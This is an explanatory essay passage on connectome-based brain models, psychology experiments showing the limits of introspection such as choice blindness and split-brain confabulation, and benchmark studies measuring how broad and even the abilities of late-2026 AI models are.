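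Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, added information about what the circuit is for. They built networks with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathways and trained them to detect movement in videos. They gave the networks no recordings of real neurons, yet the networks' activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, the trained networks together correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark.

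The researchers then kept the same wiring but gave the cells random properties instead of trained ones. These networks still predicted the responses to light and dark well, but they were poor at predicting which direction of movement a cell responds to. So the wiring map was much more useful when the researchers also knew the task.

The fly's visual system also has complicated wiring that can be described without listing every connection. The network has about 1.5 million connections, but they follow a pattern that repeats across 721 columns of cells. The researchers assumed that cells of the same type behave alike, which left only 734 numbers to set by training. Other parts of the brain may be less regular, and even this pattern involves 64 cell types, so it is far from a simple theory of vision.

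### Virtual flies in 2026

A simulated brain can also control a simulated body, but impressive behaviour doesn't always show that the brain is realistic. In 2026, the company Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of it walking in a virtual world. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon combined existing models of the fly's brain, its body and part of its visual system, and used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to make them work together.

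Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington released what they called a digital sphinx. They attached a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked, but since a worm has no legs, this ability must have come mostly from the training. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy".

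A September 2026 map of a male fly's nervous system set off more demonstrations. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. Programmers soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at how some of these demonstrations worked and found that most didn't depend on a realistic fly brain. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained heavily on a single song, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw.

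Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented a more careful model in November 2026, which Xu Yue described in China Science Daily. They connected the map to each of the 96 muscles in a simulated fly's legs and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons that carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns like those in living flies. Activating these neurons while the fly walked forwards also made it turn. This is better evidence than walking alone, because the model matched real flies' neural activity as well as their movement. The model still covers only a small part of what flies do.

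### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

Mammal brains are much harder to map. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which is about 0.2% of the mouse's brain and contains roughly 500 million synapses. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists had long thought such a map impossible.

The researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the neurons' activity with their connections. Neurons that responded to similar things were more likely to connect to each other, even after the researchers accounted for the distance between them. The genome calculation would lead us to expect general rules like this, though this one is a tendency that can't predict each connection.

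The project also produced an AI model that predicted how neurons in the mouse's visual cortex would respond to new videos. But the model learned from recordings of neural activity, so its success doesn't show how well the wiring alone could have predicted those responses. The model also doesn't predict what the mouse will do next.

### Testing neuroscience on a microprocessor

Researchers may fail to understand a brain because it has no simple principles, or because their methods can't find them. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested those methods on a chip that people already understand, the MOS 6502. It was used in early home computers and has 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring map and a simulation that recorded every transistor as the chip started the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and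 Pitfall.

They then studied the chip as neuroscientists study brains:

- **Wiring:** A program sorted the transistors into several types according to their connections. Some of the types had recognisable jobs, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor.
- **Damage:** The researchers disabled one transistor at a time. Losing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any of 1,565 made no difference. Some of the others were necessary for only one game.
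- **Responses of single parts:** Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, although none of the examples the researchers examined had a direct role in setting it.
- **Activity of whole regions:** Average activity showed rhythms like those in brains, but these were by-products of the chip's calculations. A method for finding which regions influence one another got some of the links right and missed others.
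- **Overall patterns:** An analysis of all the transistors together picked up the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory.

These results contain some truth, but they don't explain how the chip works. None of the methods revealed the cycle that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

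The damage experiment also shows how evidence from brain injuries can mislead. A neuroscientist might conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor", when the transistor does some basic operation that only Donkey Kong happened to need. The studies of patients with aphasia are less open to this mistake, because they compare many tasks and their results agree with brain scans. They show which regions an ability depends on, but not how those regions produce it.

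Jonas and Kording accept that the chip differs from a brain in many ways. Neurons are noisy and more varied than transistors. The games were a crude test, because each involves many operations at once. Disabling transistors while the chip repeated a single sum might have revealed more. But most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand than a brain, since it is smaller, simpler and completely open to experiment.

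The study therefore makes our poor understanding of the brain weaker evidence that it has no simple principles. The methods missed the chip's simple principles, so they could easily miss any in the brain. But the study doesn't show that the brain has such principles. Engineers designed the chip in parts with clear jobs, while brains evolved without selection for being easy to understand. Jonas and Kording note that if the brain is simple, someone may eventually guess how it works and confirm the guess by experiment, but if it isn't, this approach may never succeed.

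## Experiments on how well people know their own minds

Neuroscientists find it hard to work out from the outside what a brain is doing. People can report some things about their own minds quite accurately, but experiments since the 1970s suggest that many of the explanations they fluently give for their choices are guesses.

### Identical stockings

The best-known experiment, reported in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), took place in a shop. Interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

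In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon". Later, they were asked to name the first detergent that came to mind, along with examples of other things. On average, memorising a related pair doubled the chance of the answer it hinted at, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

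Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain themselves by drawing on general beliefs about what causes what. They tested this with a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Students who read a version without a description of a baby's messy crib found the scene just as moving as those who read the description, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect, so the readers were probably relying on the same beliefs as everyone else. On this theory, people can be right about their reasons when the true cause is obvious, but an outsider could identify those reasons just as well.

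The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The effect also appears only across the group. Some shoppers would have chosen the same pair wherever it lay, so we can't say that any particular shopper gave a false reason. A shopper who said that a pair felt softer might even have been describing the experience accurately, if handling that pair last made it seem softer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. Even if that's right, people who ask why someone chose something usually want to know the causes.

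### Swapped faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but three times he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

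People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Counting the swaps they mentioned only later, they noticed no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

Independent judges found the reasons people gave for swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real ones. Some people gave reasons that can't have been true, such as praising a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. Psychologists call such sincere but false explanations of one's own actions confabulations. Other people gave reasons that still fitted their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn.

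The team later ran a similar experiment with jams and teas, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half the time.

Other researchers have repeated the effect, which Johansson's team called choice blindness, but detection rates vary a good deal. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found that people in Singapore noticed 16.9% of swaps at once. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people eventually noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people noticed 40.5% of the changes researchers made to their ratings.

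### Noticing without saying so

People might notice a swap and keep quiet about it. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out, but later studies suggest it happens often. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents mentioned a swap at once, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed.

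*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this more directly. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which showed each of them the wrong picture eight times. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, the participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs and rarely said a pair had been swapped when it hadn't. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they didn't report. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten admitted making up reasons for choices they knew they hadn't made, so they were playing along rather than confabulating.

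The result shows that not mentioning a swap is poor evidence of not noticing it. It doesn't show that Johansson's participants also noticed most of their swaps, because this study's participants had more swaps to notice, saw no card trick, and had five seconds to look at each picture before explaining their choice.

People are also less likely to report a swap if they trust the experimenter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted their experiment with a fake computer error, which an actor playing a researcher came to fix. When he seemed competent, 11% of people reported the next swap, compared with 44% when he seemed incompetent. Even then, most people said nothing, and some of them probably hadn't noticed the swap. Vogel, in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, found that choice blindness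 persists even when people know to look out for swaps.

People may also change their minds. In the Singapore study, people came to prefer the face they had supposedly chosen, though the change lasted only minutes. Someone who praises the photo in their hand may therefore be giving a sincere reason for a new preference. Choice blindness seems to be real, but people probably confabulate less often than the 2005 figures suggest.

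### Explanations from half a brain

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, a picture that reaches only one half is unavailable to the other. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues studied these split-brain patients. In an experiment described in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, they showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. His right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken, and his left hand to a shovel. His speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow, but he said, "Oh, that's simple," and explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chickens. *Split-Brain*, a review of this research,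 describes another patient, Joe, whose right hemisphere received the word "Texas". He drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but his comments showed that he had no idea why.

Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for what the person does. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* notes that the patient's explanation was plausible and drew on background knowledge, much like those of Nisbett and Wilson's students.

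The experiment shows that someone can give a false reason as easily as a true one, without seeming to realise that it is a guess. But it can't show that other people are cut off from the real reasons for their choices, because surgery had cut this patient's speech off from his. Split-brain patients are also few and unusual, and *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* notes that over time they develop other ways of sharing information between the hemispheres.

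### Reading one's own mind

Carruthers, the philosopher who defends a modular view of the mind, used evidence like this to build a general theory in the 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*. Carruthers argues that we learn what we ourselves think by using the same ability that lets us work out what other people think from their words and actions. On this theory, the ability has direct access to what we see, hear, feel and imagine, including the words we say silently in our heads, but not to our beliefs or decisions. If the words "I'll ring Mum tonight" go through someone's head, they interpret them as a decision, much as they would if a friend said them aloud. The interpretation is so quick that it feels like direct knowledge.

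This theory can explain why people are usually right about themselves, since they have far more evidence about their own thoughts than about anyone else's. It can also explain why they confabulate when that evidence is misleading.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts even the direct access that Carruthers accepts, and argues that people often misreport their current experience. In one example, a person stares straight ahead and slowly brings an unknown playing card in from the side. Most people expect to recognise the card long before it reaches the centre of their vision, and are surprised by how close it has to come. Despite a lifetime of seeing, they were wrong about how much of what they see is clear.

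Schwitzgebel also points out that in the 1950s many Americans said they dreamed in black and white, whereas most people before and since have said they dream in colour. Black-and-white films and television may have changed people's beliefs about their dreams more than the dreams themselves. This is weaker evidence about how well people know their current experience, because they describe dreams from memory.

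Both examples concern general features of experience, which people may never have thought about carefully. The examples give much less reason to doubt someone who says "my tooth hurts". Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, suggest that sceptics and defenders of introspection might not contradict each other, because they disagree about what knowledge is and what to expect from introspection.

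### Thinking aloud and guided recall

In a 1980 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what is in their working memory while they solve a problem. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 aloud might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". These are real steps in the calculation, and an observer can check that they lead to the answer. The same person can't say how they remembered that seven sixes are forty-two, because only the result entered working memory.

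On this view, Nisbett and Wilson asked for the wrong information, and asked too late. The position of the stockings had probably never entered the shoppers' working memory, so they could only guess at its effect. Even information that did enter working memory may be gone by the time someone asks. In experiments on problem-solving, people who described their thinking afterwards forgot or invented a substantial amount.

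Better questions can help people recover some of the knowledge of their own choices that they seem to have lost. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the swapped-faces experiment with 30 students. After one of the swapped choices, the experimenter handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them look at it. The experimenter took them back through the choice step by step, for example by asking what they had looked at first, but never asked why they had chosen the face. Students eventually detected 80% of the swaps that were followed by an interview (20 of 25), compared with 33% of the others (16 of 48).

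The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped and could have influenced the students, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces. A bigger limitation is that remembering a face is different from knowing what caused the choice. Spending half an hour recalling a photograph should make it easier to spot a different one, whether or not the person has discovered their real reasons for choosing it. The experiment is good evidence that people can recover more of a recent experience than they first report, but weaker evidence that they can recover the causes of their choices.

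### The weights behind a choice

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured causes more directly. In their main experiments, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. In the simplest model of such choices, a person gives each home a value:

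value = *w*₁ × size + *w*₂ × kitchen + … + *w*₉ × ninth feature

and picks the home with the higher value. The *w*'s are weights that show how much each feature matters to that person. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.7 and the kitchen 0.2, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is then worth 0.65. One that scores 0.5 and 0.9 is worth 0.53, so they choose the first.

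After making their choices, people reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers then calculated the weights that best explained each person's choices, allowing for common shortcuts such as considering only one feature. The average correlation between the reported and calculated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. Many people had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the average guess was 0.44.

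People were worse at describing their method. Only 35% to 47% correctly identified the shortcuts they had used, though about 17% would have done so by guessing at random.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory implies that an observer should do as well as the person who chose. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each person's choices to someone else, and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. This is strong evidence that people know something about their choices that others can't see. It is less of a problem for Carruthers, because people could have interpreted their own silent remarks, such as "not another tiny kitchen". (*Self-Interpretability*, a 2025 paper, describes related tests on language models.)

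The experiment may also have made introspection unusually easy, because the tables listed every feature and the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, found a correlation of only about 0.4 between how important parents said each feature was and its actual weight in their choices. In one of its experiments, about 16% of the decisions would have been different if parents had used the weights they stated.

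### Which states people can report

People know the current contents of their minds best, such as a tune in their head or the next step in a sum, although they can be wrong about finer details of experience. They are also fairly good at judging how sure they are. Morris and colleagues cite several studies in which people's confidence in their choices matched how good the choices were, and Marchant and colleagues report that people can tell how much effort and time a decision took.

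Reports about the causes of choices are much less reliable. People are most accurate when they have deliberately weighed a feature, and least accurate when they would never have suspected the cause. For example, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help someone who seemed to be having a seizure if others could hear it too. Nisbett and Wilson recount that Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had affected them, but the participants kept denying it.

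People have no introspective access to the neural mechanisms behind their thoughts. Someone who remembers their mother's maiden name can't say how they recalled it, let alone which neurons were involved. Scientists have several competing models of how the brain builds up evidence until it reaches a decision, and Morris and colleagues doubt that anyone could tell by introspection which one is right.

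Research can reveal mechanisms that people can't detect by introspection. For example, nobody can feel that their eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. Thomas Young proposed the three kinds in 1802, partly because people can match other colours by mixing three, and researchers confirmed them in the 1960s by measuring the light that single cells in the eye absorb.

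## Tests of how broad and how even AI abilities are

People have uneven abilities and can't fully explain how they use them. Until recently, no machine came close to human ability, so nobody could test whether a machine of similar ability would share these traits. The best AI systems of late 2026 can do enough different things for researchers to measure how broad and how even their abilities are.

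### Games without instructions

One of the most striking results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The games come with no instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what their actions do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they require only very basic knowledge, so training on most of the internet should help little.

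ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.43%. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. It scored 99.9% with software that also kept its hidden reasoning.

Users can adjust how much reasoning a model does before it acts. With the standard setup, Astra reached 62.7% only at the highest reasoning setting. When the software preserved Astra's earlier reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest setting. So its weaker result probably came more from losing track of what it had learned than from being unable to work out the rules.

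Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Counting actions is close to measuring how fast a system learns something new, which is how Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure progress. The result also partly answers Joscha Bach's complaint that LLMs need the entire internet to learn. Astra needed a huge amount of text before it could play, but it then needed less practice at each game than people did.

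The games are much simpler than the real world, with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

### Mathematics, office work and freelance jobs

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The hardest, in Tier 4, are at the level of professional research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 97.6% of the Tier 4 problems. Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on mathematicians' earlier bound of 240.

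OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can do computer tasks using ordinary software. Astra scored 72.6%, including some credit for unfinished tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. Astra scored 79.5% on a later version, OSWorld 2.1, and a model that Anthropic released in November scored 89.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

AI does less well on whole projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often people judge the result to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with 20.8% for Astra.

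The best AI therefore still fails at most of these projects. But the index compares it with a different specialist on each project. Very few people could do 41% of a mix of freelance jobs to a professional standard, although each freelancer can do most jobs in their own field. A score of 41.3% is therefore above the level of most individuals but below that of a whole workforce.

### Questions that people find easy

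Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam*, testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, and those in each family test the same skill with different details. Each model answered every question six times.

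The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would manage 16 in a row only

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of the time. The real figure is higher because models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly.

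There is no equivalent figure for people, because each person answered a question only once. People got 90.8% right, which is lower than the best models, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only the families whose original question at least three out of four people could answer. All four people were right on 63% of the original questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of Astra, would get a question right on all four attempts 97.5% of the time. This comparison is rough, because four people differ from one another more than four attempts by the same model do. Still, it suggests that unreliability on easy questions separates AI from people less clearly than the exam's name implies.

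About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, though only 58% of the questions included one. The models usually misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on a test made up entirely of visual questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Each question went into the test only after three people had answered it correctly. GPT-6 Astra was right at least once in three tries on 65.6% of the questions, but on only 27.5% of those that involved counting. Su and colleagues had removed the questions that AI models answered easily, so the scores don't measure how often Astra misreads an ordinary picture. They still show that it has serious visual weaknesses that most people lack.

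### Whether AGI has arrived

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that "we've achieved AGI", but he was using an unusual standard (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, but pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. He also put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

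Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended Astra's launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra's 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index is good evidence that it doesn't meet that definition.

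Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed but added that the term matters to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Huang and Brockman both have a financial interest in the answer, so their statements add little to the test results.

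Chen and colleagues, the four academics who argued in February that LLMs are generally intelligent, make a more careful case. According to Johnson, they judge LLMs by the kind of evidence people accept for one another's intelligence, which they divide into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad and doctoral-level work in several fields. The third is revolutionary discoveries, which few people make. They think the best LLMs have already met the first two. They also argue that critics shouldn't demand perfection or mastery of every subject, because no human has either.

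The same evidence may prove less about a machine than about a person, even though it is fair to hold both to the same standard. We know from long experience that a person who can win a mathematical olympiad can almost certainly count coffee mugs. LLMs have a different pattern of strengths, so their success at hard tasks is a much less reliable sign that they can do easy ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by testing ten abilities separately, with up to 10 points for each. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 for visual processing and 0 for long-term memory storage, which means learning new things and keeping them. Later models would probably score higher, but one that still got 0 for memory storage couldn't score above 90. Google DeepMind has proposed a similar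 standard, which requires a system to match the median adult in each of ten areas.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), one advantage of this approach is that it fixes the list of abilities in advance, so nobody can declare success after testing only the ones a system is good at. But requiring every human ability may be too strict a test of general intelligence. Some people with severe amnesia can't form new long-term memories, yet they can still reason about unfamiliar problems. Astra's case is a little like theirs, since it did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when software stored information for it.

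Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, helped to write the Hendrycks definition. When Huang declared again in September that "AGI has arrived", Marcus replied, correctly, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester recounts this exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, and objects that Marcus then changed the standard to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. If so, most people would fail them too, and an AI's failure wouldn't show that it was below the human level.

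Walsh told Information Age he was very confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The counting questions in HumanSightBench look like good candidates.

AI has reached general intelligence by Chen's standard, but not by Hendrycks's or that of OpenAI's charter. The best systems aren't yet human-equivalent, mainly because they misread images, fail at many long projects and don't retain what they learn from experience. But they exceed most people at much difficult work, and the gaps are closing quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in about a year.

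### One factor across many models

No single model is best at everything, as a comparison of two leading ones shows.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions, with tools) | 57.2% | 74.2% |
| OSWorld 2.1 | 79.5% | 89.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Humanity's First Exam, single try | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| Humanity's First Exam, 16 in a row | 83.4% | 73.7% |

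Even so, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer (2026) analysed models' benchmark scores the way psychologists analyse people's scores on a set of ability tests. A single factor explained 90% of the variance among 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found 66% across 591 models. The equivalent factor in people, called g, typically explains 40% to 60% according to Krakauer, and 25% to 50% according to de la Fuente and colleagues.

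Some of this is due to progress, because if newer models are better at everything, all the scores will correlate. Krakauer therefore estimated how fast scores on each benchmark were rising, and looked only at whether a model was better or worse than expected for its release date. The factor still explained 77%.

The number of tests affects these percentages, so the correlations are a fairer comparison. After adjustment for release date, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.71, compared with about 0.3 for human ability tests. With ten tests, a single factor would explain 74% of the variance if the average correlation were 0.71, and 37% if it were 0.3. Abilities therefore seem to correlate much more strongly across AI models than across people.

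This doesn't show that each model has one general ability. Making a model bigger and training it on more data tends to raise all its scores, even if separate parts of the model handle separate tasks. Most LLMs also learn from much the same text, and their developers try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores measure achievement rather than intelligence.

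Krakauer argues that AI models are becoming more specialised. On four of the benchmarks, the main factor explained 92% of the variance among models released in the year to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The 64% figure comes from just four models, as Krakauer acknowledges. It could also be lower because, once every model scores close to the maximum on a benchmark, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks.

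He also looked at what remained after removing the main factor from all five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations were then negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of specialisation that the general factor had been hiding. But simple arithmetic produces nearly the same result. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the main factor, so once it is gone, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. For five equally variable scores that add up to zero, the average correlation is always

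−1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25

The average therefore gives no evidence about specialisation, but the individual correlations are more informative. Scores in competition mathematics correlated with scores in advanced science (0.59), and scores in school arithmetic correlated with scores in programming (0.53). These pairs suggest that models differ by type of task rather than by subject, with some better at deep reasoning and others at carrying out routine steps.

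### Training in one domain

If a model's abilities rely on the same internal mechanisms, training it in one domain should improve its performance in others, but the evidence for this is mixed. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning. For most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other domains.

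Huan and colleagues trained a single model further on mathematics alone, in two ways, and found that the method strongly affected its other abilities. When the model learned to imitate worked solutions, it often lost some of those abilities. The version that tried problems for itself and received a reward for correct answers improved in other domains as well.

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used the reward method in six domains. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved when the model trained on other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved only when the model trained on those tasks. Mathematics, programming and science are common in the text that LLMs first learn from, so training on other domains may have drawn out abilities the model already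 had rather than creating new ones.

Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the details may have changed, but they show that far transfer is possible in LLMs. The best-controlled studies of brain training in people found almost none. People in those studies practised tasks such as holding items in memory, and few studies could give anyone the equivalent of an LLM's months of intensive training, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Training that improves one unpractised ability can also worsen another, which is the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues warn about.

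### Specialised units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) searched 18 LLMs for specialised parts with the method neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They picked the units that responded more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. When they switched these units off, the models became much worse at language tasks. Switching off random units didn't have this effect.

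This is good evidence that training can produce specialised parts without anyone designing them. It also qualifies, without refuting, Agüera y Arcas's view that LLMs have no clean separation between language and reasoning. Researchers would need a model that had lost its language but could still reason to show a separation like the one in people with aphasia. That is hard to test, because an LLM normally has to read a problem and write out the answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialised for reasoning and for understanding other people, and found them in only some models. Models can apparently reach similar abilities with different internal arrangements.

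Some LLMs process each word with only a subset of their weights. Developers call these subsets "experts" and let training determine which experts handle each word. Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, checked whether the experts in one such model specialised by subject. They found no obvious pattern by topic, and papers on biology and philosophy used much the same experts. The division of work among the experts seemed to depend more on grammar and layout than on subject.

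The mistakes in Humanity's First Exam also fit poorly with the idea that a model is a simple collection of modules. A model with a faulty counting module should tend to fail all four questions in a counting family, but failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any mistakes had only one wrong answer out of four.

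Present evidence suggests that LLMs have some specialised parts, but that their abilities don't divide neatly by domain. This counts against the view that human-equivalent AI must be a set of separate abilities for separate kinds of problem. The conclusion is provisional, because the models in these studies were well below human level, and the best models may be organised differently.

### Different strengths and weaknesses

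People and AI models both have uneven abilities, but their strengths and weaknesses differ. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues originally collected, people were least accurate in mathematics and reasoning (76% and 77%) and most accurate in vision (84%). On the final set, the models were most accurate in mathematics (98%) and least accurate in vision (83%). Across 19 narrower skills, the correlation between human and AI accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for the models.

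Kelly and colleagues wrote all the questions to catch models out, so the exact figures depend on which questions they chose. But the reversal makes sense. Human ancestors relied on sight for millions of years, whereas long chains of formal reasoning are recent. LLMs learned mainly from text, which contains plenty of mathematics and logic but leaves out most of what a person sees in a day.

More reasoning doesn't make up for a model's mistakes about what is in a picture, such as miscounting the mugs. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned, its score for answering consistently fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. This resembles the division in people between shared machinery for difficult problems and specialised machinery for perception. The difference may also arise simply because mathematical questions take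 more steps.

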